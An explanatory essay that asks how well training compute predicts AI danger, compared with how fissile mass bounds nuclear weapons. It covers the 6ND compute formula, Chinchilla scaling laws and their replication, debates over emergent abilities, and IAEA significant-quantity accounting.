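# Training compute and critical mass: how firmly each measure predicts danger

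## What is being compared, and why?

Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into producing an AI model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Developers can estimate the count before a training run begins, and a large run needs many expensive chips, so lawmakers and researchers have adopted it as a trigger for oversight. Above a certain number of FLOP, a developer has obligations to the authorities. Nuclear safeguards use mass in a similar way. Inspectors account for plutonium and enriched uranium by weight because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of such material, called the critical mass.

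The two practices together suggest the claim that a FLOP count is to dangerous AI what a mass of plutonium is to a bomb. Few people state it so bluntly, but anyone who sets a legal threshold in FLOP relies on at least a weak version of it, because the threshold makes sense only if the amount of compute indicates, at least roughly, what the finished model can do.

### How a model comes about, and what the count measures

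A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the text and on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters, and training is the search for good values for them.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024), from Meta, divides training into two stages, as is still usual. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token a little more probable. This teaches the model the structure of language and much about the world, but it learns to follow instructions only in post-training, which the paper defines as any training outside pretraining. Post-training also strongly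 improved Llama 3's coding and reasoning. It consisted mainly of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and a method that shifts the model towards answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Meta avoided the more complex kinds, which it said tend to be less stable and harder to scale. Practice has since changed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes the second stage of training its models as reinforcement learning.

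After training, the parameters normally stay fixed while people use the model. Each token it produces requires another pass through the model, which also takes compute, but training compute does not include this.

Most published counts are estimates from a short formula:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), whose lead author was the same Jared Kaplan. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2N operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters requires going back through the network, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is therefore 6N per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

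Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of Meta's 2024 models, has 4.05 × 10^11 parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 1.56 × 10^13 tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The Llama Team published the same figure. A machine performing 10^18 operations per second would need about 440 days to do that much computation. (A FLOP count is a total number of operations, whereas chip makers quote speeds in operations per second, often with a nearly identical abbreviation.) By the same reasoning, producing one token with the finished model takes about 2N, or 8 × 10^11 FLOP, so users would have to generate about 47 trillion tokens to use as much compute as pretraining did.

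The formula is a rough approximation. When D is the number of pretraining tokens, it covers only pretraining, which is a significant omission for a model whose second stage of training uses a lot of compute. It also drops a term for the length of text the model handles at once, which the 2020 paper justified for models that are wide enough relative to that length. Researchers also don't always agree on how to count N. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the 2020 study left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary and word positions, while the best-known later study of scaling, nicknamed Chinchilla, counted all parameters. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows the common convention of counting only these active parameters. A model with a trillion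 parameters in total could therefore have an N of fifty billion.

Very different models can also have similar values of C, because C is a product of N and D. *UberWeb* estimates 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion training tokens, and 4.8 × 10^22 for one with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. For any given C, some split between N and D gives the best predictions of text, but developers often depart from it on purpose. Meta trained its smaller Llama 3 models for much longer than the optimum because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. So even before considering better algorithms or reinforcement learning, a FLOP count measures how much computation went into training but not how well the developer used it.

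Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. That limit is less than three times the compute Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the remark surprised the field.

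### Measures that adjust the count

The same number of FLOP achieves more in some years than in others, so researchers also speak of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for algorithmic progress. It is the amount of compute an older method would have needed for the same result. If a developer uses 10^25 FLOP to get a result that would have taken the older method 4 × 10^25, the effective compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The figure is meaningful only if the older method is specified.

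The compute-equivalent gain applies the same idea to a single improvement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines it as C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model and C′ is the estimated compute that an unimproved model would have needed to match that model's performance with the improvement added. A gain of 5 on a mathematics benchmark means that the improvement raised performance on that benchmark as much as five times the training compute would have. The gain may be smaller on other tasks, since learning to use a calculator helps with arithmetic and little else, whereas more pretraining tends to help with tasks of all kinds. The paper uses training compute as the common unit because earlier research had found it closely related to general capability, so using the measure means assuming much of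 the relation in dispute.

A capability index is based on test results rather than compute. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that took several of the benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI.

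### Who draws the comparison

The best-known early users of the nuclear comparison were thinking about institutions, not FLOP. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025), which criticizes the comparison, collects several examples. In 2019, Bill Gates likened AI to nuclear technology as both promising and dangerous. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI later argued that AI needs an international regulator on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked in an interview whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer. He did not quite accept the parallel, but he called for an international institution and gave the IAEA as a model. Such calls have continued. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic went to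 the United Nations to ask for global cooperation, warning of a loss of human control and of systems in the wrong hands (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026).

Other writers compare chips more specifically to fissile material. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, sketches an "IAEA for AI" that would spread the technology's benefits as well as keep it safe. The agency would track chips around the world and check that developers had used their compute for the purposes they declared, much as the IAEA monitors fissile material. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* proposes a registry that lists the owner of every advanced AI chip, and cites the registries for nuclear material as a precedent. Such a registry is fairly practical, since fewer than two dozen facilities can make these chips and the manufacturers already put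 hard-to-remove numbers on them. Haydn Belfield, co-author of a report on computing power and AI governance, argued in a University of Cambridge announcement that nuclear regulation focuses on an input that has to go through a long, difficult and expensive process. His report likens AI training to uranium enrichment. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Bring ban faster SIMD semiconductors into the Overton window*, makes the comparison most bluntly, calling a broad class of parallel processors "the enriched uranium of AI".

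These proposals mix two separate ideas, control and prediction. If a dangerous technology needs a scarce input, governments can control the technology by watching the input. If the danger also depends on the amount of the input, they can use the amount to predict the danger. Chips matter mostly for control. A chip is a machine, more like a centrifuge than the uranium inside it, and owning ten thousand chips does not determine what anyone will do with them. A FLOP threshold depends on prediction, and here the comparison with physical material is already weak. An inspector can weigh plutonium, but a training run leaves behind a file of parameters, whose size reflects the number of parameters (N) and not the amount of training data (D). The inspector therefore cannot work out the training compute (C) by measuring the file, and has to rely on records of the run.

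### The case against the nuclear model

In the online magazine AI Frontiers, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, give three reasons why AI policy should not start from nuclear non-proliferation.

AI is far more general than nuclear fission. Fission has one geopolitically decisive application, the bomb, and a modest civilian one, supplying less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has uses in almost every sector, and anyone can download and modify many advanced models. Horowitz and Kahn accept that a model might help an unskilled person develop a weapon of mass destruction, though in mid-2025 they thought it unsettled whether the risk was real. They add that more physics PhDs would also help countries get such weapons, yet nobody regulates doctorates as weapons.

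The argument relies more on excludability, the extent to which someone can keep others from getting a thing. A chain reaction needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and both are hard to get. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no input as excludable as these. Compute comes closest, and they concede that its supply is concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, while Nvidia dominates design. But smugglers have reportedly moved advanced chips into China on a large scale, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms can substitute for hardware. Trained models are software, which people can copy without limit. Horowitz and Kahn describe the non-proliferation regime as in essence an export cartel, which works only while its members hold something that outsiders cannot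 get without them. They think export controls on chips delay the spread of AI but do not stop it.

Their remaining reason is that nuclear weapons and AI differ in strategic value. Having even an old, crude nuclear weapon changes a state's position in the world, whereas the value of AI, like that of engines or aircraft carriers, rises with performance. They accept that a future superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead, but they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven. For examples of how to govern AI, they would look to the US Food and Drug Administration and to bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

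A reader of the article's newsletter edition, who claimed to have worked on the non-proliferation agreements of the 1970s and 80s, replied that nine countries now have nuclear weapons, so the exclusion was never as tight as the article implies. Excludability is then a matter of degree, and chips may simply be less excludable. The expectation that the chip supply will spread out is also open to question, because it is a forecast.

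Excludability affects whether governments can control compute, but not how well compute predicts danger. Almost anyone can make alcohol, yet blood alcohol predicts impairment well enough for the law to use it. Similarly, a FLOP count could be an excellent guide to what a model can do even if chips leaked everywhere, or a poor one even if governments controlled every chip. Two of the article's smaller points do concern prediction. If algorithms improve, the same FLOP count corresponds to more capability each year. And if the value of AI rises smoothly, compute may have no equivalent of critical mass, in which case people have to choose where to set any threshold.

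### From compute to danger

The mass of fissile material directly affects whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. Training compute is connected to harm less directly, and the claim that it predicts danger depends on three intermediate links.

One relationship is between compute and pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average, over all tokens in that text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers often quote it as perplexity, the exponential of that average. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens. Developers can record both compute and loss precisely, so this is where one would hope to find something like a physical law.

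The next link is from loss to capability, meaning what the finished model can do. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also stresses that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so a model can improve a great deal in that stage while its recorded loss stays the same.

The last link, from capability to danger, is the least measured. A high score on a general index shows that a model is good at many things, but whether it can do serious harm depends on which things, who has access to it and what safeguards are in place. A model that is dangerous in one field could also score low. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field.

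## How firmly does the amount of fissile material settle what a weapon can do?

Some atomic nuclei split when a neutron hits them. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and a few more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. A chain reaction occurs when each round of fissions sets off the next. Fissile materials are those whose nuclei can be split by neutrons of any energy, including slow ones. The best known are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The number in each name is the total of protons and neutrons in the nucleus, which differs between isotopes of the same element.

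### Why there is a minimum mass

Whether a chain reaction continues depends on the effective multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. The other neutrons escape or are absorbed by nuclei that don't split. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons, there are about 1,000 × k^n after n rounds of fission. With k at 0.9, only about five remain after fifty rounds, and the reaction dies out. With k at 1.1, there are about 117,000 after fifty rounds, and the number is still rising. Engineers call a body of material subcritical when k is below 1, critical when k is exactly 1 and the reaction holds steady, and supercritical when k is above 1.

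A fission of uranium-235 releases about 2.5 neutrons on average, so k reaches 1 when 1/2.5 of them, or 40 percent, cause another fission. Size matters because fissions release neutrons throughout the volume of the material, while neutrons escape through its surface. A sphere of radius r has a surface of 4πr² and a volume of 4πr³/3, which gives it 3/r units of surface for each unit of volume. Doubling the radius halves that ratio, so a smaller share of the neutrons gets out. Physicists write the effect as a product:

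k = k∞ × P

Here k∞ is the value k would have in an endless block of the material, and P is the probability that a neutron does not leak out. P is close to zero for a speck and approaches 1 as the block grows. If k∞ is greater than 1, the product reaches 1 at some size, and the mass at that size is the critical mass. If k∞ is less than 1, no amount is enough. This is true of natural uranium metal on its own, since only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235. The first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, could run on natural uranium in 1942 only because its builders added graphite to slow the neutrons down.

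Critical mass depends on the isotope and on the material's purity, density, shape, temperature and surroundings, so a published figure means little without its conditions. For a bare sphere at normal density, the usual figures are about 52 kg for uranium-235 and about 10 kg for plutonium-239. Governments keep much of the detail for other conditions secret.

Even in the nuclear case, reaching critical mass is necessary for a bomb but not sufficient, because it only makes a sustained chain reaction possible. Operators of a power reactor keep a chain reaction steady, with k at 1, for months at a time. Workers have also brought too much material together by accident. The resulting bursts of radiation have killed people nearby, but such accidents do not produce a massive nuclear explosion.

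### The energy ceiling

Physics also limits how much energy a given mass can release. The fission of one uranium-235 nucleus yields about 3.2 × 10^-11 joules, and a kilogram contains about 2.56 × 10^24 nuclei. If every one of them split, the total would be:

(2.56 × 10^24) × (3.2 × 10^-11) ≈ 8 × 10^13 joules

The complete fission of one kilogram of uranium-235 releases about as much heat as burning 2,800 tonnes of coal, and plutonium-239 releases nearly the same amount. This energy depends on how tightly protons and neutrons are bound in heavy nuclei and in the lighter ones that fission leaves behind, so no weapon design can change it.

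This ceiling is far below the total energy in the material. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram of anything corresponds to 9 × 10^16 joules, and complete fission releases only about 0.09 percent of that. No improvement in fission technology could make one gram of plutonium release close to as much energy as a kilogram does through fission, because about nine tenths of the gram's mass would have to turn into energy. Annihilation with antimatter could do that, but making the antimatter would take more energy than the annihilation would release.

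Real weapons release less energy than their fissile material could. As the reaction releases energy, the material heats up and flies apart, more neutrons escape, and k drops below 1 before all the material has fissioned. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima fissioned less than 2 percent of its uranium. How much of the material fissions depends on the design, so two weapons with the same mass of uranium can differ greatly in yield. An inspector who knows the mass can calculate the most energy the material could release, but not the yield of a particular device.

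The mass of fissile material also limits only the energy that material can release. Thermonuclear weapons get part of their energy from the fusion of light elements, so the weight of their plutonium or enriched uranium does not cap their total yield. This added fusion energy is the nearest nuclear equivalent to an AI capability that comes from a source outside the compute count. It weakens the claim that mass bounds what a weapon can do, though a thermonuclear weapon still needs fissile material to set it off.

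### Significant quantities

Inspectors use the significant quantity as an accounting rule instead of critical mass, because critical mass varies with conditions they may not know. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which one cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive device. The current figures are 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235), and 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium.

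These quantities allow for unavoidable losses when people convert and machine the material. They are not physical constants, and the agency warns readers not to confuse them with critical masses. The plutonium figure is somewhat below the critical mass of a bare plutonium sphere, and the figure for highly enriched uranium is about half the critical mass of a bare sphere of that uranium.

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* traces the agency's figures for significant quantities to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a group of technical experts who advise the agency. The standard safeguards agreement set the objective of detecting the diversion of significant quantities in good time, but its drafters left the key terms undefined. The experts decided to put numbers on the quantity, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection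 and the probability of a false alarm. In 1977 they proposed values as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on that basis.

The four numbers depend on one another. At a plant that handles plutonium as a powder or in solution, inspectors compare the amount that should be there with the amount they measure. The two rarely agree exactly, even when nothing is missing, because every measurement has some error. In the mid-1990s the agency aimed for a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity, with at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, inspectors can keep false alarms to 5 percent by raising the alarm only when the discrepancy exceeds 1.645σ. A loss must then be at least 2.93σ for them to have a 90 percent chance of detecting it. To meet the goal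 for a significant quantity of 8 kg of plutonium, σ can be no more than 8/2.93, or about 2.7 kg. If the significant quantity were 4 kg, the limit would be about 1.4 kg.

Large plants may not manage that. One illustration from the period supposed a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, where inspectors had a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss only if it was as large as 16 kg. They could have had a 79 percent chance of noticing an 8 kg loss, but only by accepting a false alarm 21 percent of the time. An alarm would lead to more checking, not an accusation, but checking takes staff and money. Plutonium is much easier to measure than the compute behind a finished model, but weighing it at an industrial plant still involves an error of kilograms.

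As well as mass, the IAEA considers how long it would take to turn each form of material into finished metal components, assuming that the facilities already exist and everything else is ready. It estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Eight kilograms of plutonium is one significant quantity whether it is metal or still in irradiated fuel, but inspectors have much less time to notice the loss of the metal.

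### The dispute over the figures

Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, are among the best-known critics of these values. In August 1994 they wrote to Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, and their organisation announced publicly that nuclear explosives need far less material than the agency acknowledged. Five days after their letter, the Wall Street Journal reported that the agency itself considered its plutonium threshold too high. The agency was reviewing its safeguards at the time and planned to re-examine what changing the values would involve. Cochran and Paine made the technical case at more length in a 1995 paper. But the plutonium figure is still 8 kg, and both uranium figures are the same as in the agency's first glossary, from 1980.

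The IAEA has held that its "significant quantity" values are aids to planning. If so, showing that someone could build a weapon with less material does not by itself prove the values wrong. George Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, agrees that writers often misdescribe a significant quantity as the minimum needed for a bomb or the approximate amount in one like the Nagasaki bomb. But he also thinks the system arguably has a hole if enough material for a weapon could go missing without the agency noticing.

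The United States Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's. Moore attributes the difference to each body's assumptions about the adversary, which is plausible because an experienced weapons programme needs less material than a beginner. He estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted 4 kg, because inspectors plan their visits so that nobody can divert a significant quantity between one visit and the next. He describes the agency as chronically short of money, which makes the choice of figure a political matter among the member states.

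Calling the figure a planning aid does not quite answer the critics, because the agency defines a significant quantity by what is physically possible. The figure can therefore be wrong, unlike the number of inspections in a year, which is purely a choice. If a capable state could make a device from less than 8 kg, the figure is too high, however useful it is for planning. The agency could reply that it uses the word "approximate" and has to plan for many states at once. That is a reasonable defence of a compromise, but it doesn't show that the number is right.

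Other parts of safeguards also combine physics and choice. Uranium's critical mass changes gradually with enrichment, with no sudden shift at 20 percent uranium-235, and Moore's article responds to a debate about the weapons potential of uranium just below that line. The list of materials is also partly a matter of convention. Neptunium and americium fall outside the legal definition of special fissionable material, but the IAEA monitors separated stocks of both and recognises that americium may be usable in an explosive device.

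### What stays fixed

A critical mass is a limit found in nature. Once someone has specified the isotope, density, shape and other conditions, k reaches 1 at a definite mass, and no committee can vote to move it. The 8 kg figure is a line set by convention. Experts chose it with the physics in mind, but also with a view to what inspectors could measure, and the agency could replace it next year without any change in plutonium. The two are easy to confuse because both come in kilograms. (Whether a conventional line can still be useful is a separate question.)

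Engineering skill affects how much material a weapon needs, so the practical minimum is less fixed than the phrase "critical mass" suggests. The limit on energy is firmer, since eight kilograms of plutonium-239 can release no more energy through fission today than in 1977, when the experts proposed that figure. AI developers have no similar assurance that a given FLOP count sets a fixed limit on what a model can do.

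Fissile material also decays slowly enough that a record of its amount stays useful. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so 8 kg loses only about 23 grams in a century. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. One exception is plutonium-241, a fissile isotope usually mixed with plutonium-239. Its half-life is about 14 years, so nuclear material accountants have to allow for its decay. They can do this precisely because the decay rate is known and does not depend on later discoveries.

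Unlike a model, plutonium can't be copied, so a state that gives away half its stock has only half left. To make more, it has to irradiate uranium in a reactor and then chemically separate the plutonium from the used fuel. Making highly enriched uranium requires an enrichment plant. Inspectors can look for the industrial facilities that both routes need.

Inspectors don't always find the fissile material a country produces. India, Israel, Pakistan, Iraq and South Africa all produced material for their weapons programmes at sites outside safeguards. Only Iraq was violating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the others had not joined it at the time. After the Gulf War of 1991 revealed Iraq's secret programme, the International Atomic Energy Agency put much more effort into looking for undeclared facilities. A count of declared material leaves out whatever a country hides, and a register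 of training runs would likewise leave out undeclared runs.

For material that inspectors know about, the link between mass and energy comes from constants that physicists can measure in a laboratory. Scaling laws, the best-known regularities for training compute, are curves that researchers fitted to the results of training runs.

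## What kind of law connects training compute with capability?

### From compute to loss

The best-known scaling law relates a model's pretraining loss to its size and to the amount of text in its training. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the Chinchilla study, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the losses:

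L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because most sentences can continue in more than one way. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. More compute can shrink only A/N^α and B/D^β, which together make up the reducible loss.

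A developer with a budget of C = 6ND has to divide it between parameters and tokens. Under this formula the loss is lowest when N grows in proportion to C^0.45 and D in proportion to C^0.55. Both terms of the reducible loss then shrink at the same rate:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) ≈ C^−0.154

Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30 percent, since 10^−0.154 is about 0.70. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

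The team tested its findings by training a model, also called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For those numbers the formula gives:

1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

With ten times the compute, N would grow 2.8-fold and D 3.5-fold, and the loss would fall to about 1.86. Perplexity would fall from 6.9 to 6.4. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 5.4.

Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters and much less training text. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, and matching Chinchilla's loss by adding compute alone would have taken almost four times as much compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by more than 7 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The law was therefore a good practical guide to training a model much larger than those used to fit it.

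This curve has no threshold. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by the same share, whether from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP or from 10^25 to 10^26. A chain reaction dies out just below critical mass and grows just above it, whereas models trained with slightly less or slightly more compute than any given FLOP figure have almost the same loss. Lawmakers may have good reasons to choose one figure over another, but the shape of the curve doesn't provide any.

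### Constants with error bars

Physicists can explain from geometry and the behaviour of neutrons why k rises with size. Hoffmann and colleagues also used some theory, deriving their three terms from a standard way of breaking down prediction error. Theoretical results for simpler cases suggested exponents of about 1/2, but the fitted exponents were lower and could be found only from the training runs.

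Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a chart in the 2022 paper, using the position of each dot for the model's size and compute and its colour for the loss. Their constants came out differently:

| Fit | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
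| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The standard error on the new B is about 1,293, so even the better fit leaves that constant very uncertain. The original paper had reported margins of error so narrow that, by the replicators' estimate, they would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of its lead authors later explained that the fitting software had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, so it stopped searching too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 for publication made the fit even worse.

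For Chinchilla, the old constants give a loss of 1.94 and the new ones 1.97, a difference of less than 2 percent. The two fits differ far more in the reducible loss, the part that further scaling could remove, which is 0.25 under the old constants and 0.16 under the new. Ten times the compute cuts that part by 30 percent under the old constants and 34 percent under the new. The old constants also imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team trained Chinchilla on 20. The new constants give about 20.

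Physicists also revise their constants, so the correction alone is no reason to distrust the law. But the half-life of plutonium-239 is the same for every sample, while these constants apply to one type of network, one collection of text and one way of cutting text into tokens. They also depend on the training schedule. The 2020 study of scaling advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. The Chinchilla team found that both should grow by about the same factor, a little over three, and attributed part of the difference to the earlier study's use of one fixed schedule for all its models.

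Researchers have not settled on the shape of the curve either. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a rival on the same training runs. Both fit almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.995 for Chinchilla and 0.998 for the rival (1 would be a perfect fit). But for models larger than those used in the fit, the rival's error was about a third of Chinchilla's. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts the loss of larger runs poorly, and that its errors grow with the gap in compute. The 2022 Chinchilla paper noted a slight bend in the relation between compute and the lowest achievable loss, which made projections from the smallest models differ from those based on larger ones. A close fit to existing runs is therefore weaker evidence about the next, larger run than the R² suggests.

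### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Loss falls smoothly, but a model's abilities might still change abruptly. Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples in *Emergent abilities of large language models* (2022). Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes how performance, plotted against the logarithm of training compute, stays at a trivial level for a long stretch and then rises sharply at a point nobody knew how to predict.

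This looks much more like critical mass than the loss curve does. But Wei's team never proposed a fixed amount of compute for each ability. They cautioned that the scale at which an ability first appears depends on several factors, and that another model may develop the same ability with less training compute.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that the jumps in capability came largely from how researchers scored the models. *How quickly do large language models learn unexpected skills*, in Nautilus, describes their work on addition problems. If a model earns credit only for a completely correct sum, it seems to learn addition all at once. When the team instead measured how much of the digit sequence was right, performance improved gradually with model size.

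To see how this can happen, suppose an answer has ten digits and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is p^10, which is about 0.1 percent when p is 0.5, 11 percent at 0.8, 35 percent at 0.9, and 90 percent at 0.99. If p rises steadily, someone who looks only at complete answers sees almost no success and then a steep climb.

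Other scientists thought this did not fully explain away emergence. Du and colleagues (2024) used 12 datasets to plot performance against pretraining loss instead of size or compute. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold that was the same for all those tasks. Meanwhile, performance on other tasks kept improving. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) still lists both explanations: some jumps may come from the scoring, and others may be real breaks tied to a level of loss.

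The scoring explanation offers only limited reassurance about danger, because many real-world tasks are worth little until every step is right. A program that is 90 percent correct, for example, may not run at all. The all-or-nothing score matters most for such tasks, even if a score that gives partial credit would have given warning. Neither side of the dispute gives a critical number of FLOP. Du's threshold is a level of loss, and the compute needed to reach it depends on the data and the method. In a LessWrong discussion of the Schaeffer paper, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*, one commenter wrote that "Trendlines are not caused by the laws of physics," objecting to the treatment of smooth curves as explanations.

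### Forecasting test results

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a model's loss as highly predictable from training compute, but its abilities as far less predictable. Later work has quantified this difference.

Samir Gadre and colleagues reported that a model's average error across tasks follows its loss closely. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined 46 tasks from that study individually. On just 18 of them (39 percent), scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores jumped, fluctuated, reversed direction, got worse or followed no trend.

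They also found that the choice of text for measuring loss can change the conclusion. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a question-answering test called CoQA. Which collection seemed to give better test results for a given loss depended on whether they measured loss on C4 or on program code. They also compared ten tasks that appeared in both Gadre's study and another, and three scaled differently in the two. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. The two studies had set up the test differently, including the number of answer choices.

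Some of that irregularity comes from the evidence rather than the models. In one study, a task showed no trend only because the models tested covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues also limit their conclusion to current practice and think better methods might make such forecasts reliable.

Average performance is easier to predict than performance on a single task. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plots average accuracy on five tests against loss, and models of every size, trained with different strategies for stretching the available data, all fall on a single curve. Small models score close to chance on harder tests, such as mathematics problems and programming, so for those the paper uses the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which also produces one curve. This is a good result, but it covers only averages and probabilities from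 one team's models. Someone worried about a particular ability needs to know whether a model will succeed at that task, which is much closer to what Lourie's team examined.

Some developers include more test-like material in training than others do, which also obscures the relation between compute and capability. *Training on the Test Task* (2024) compares 53 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on school mathematics problems. After the researchers gave every model the same extra training for the test, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, and the scores of smaller models predicted those of larger ones well. The underlying relation may thus be more regular than published scores suggest, but an official would need to give the models this extra training to see it.

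Loss also has clear failures as a predictor. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work on machine translation in which loss kept falling while the translations got worse. The paper looks for better predictors, trying to forecast a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy late in training from versions that had used about an eighteenth of the compute. Results also differ between fields of science. *Predict before you train* (2026) compares 141 versions of models trained on particle-physics data and finds that those with lower loss are better at filtering out unwanted background events. The paper cautions that this does not show how a model would do on arbitrary new physics questions. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that loss fell steadily with scale for models trained on chemical data,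 while results varied widely from task to task.

The largest public test of loss as a guide to capability comes from OpenAI. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure of progress, and published figures for OpenAI's own models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, count 13 models in those figures, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

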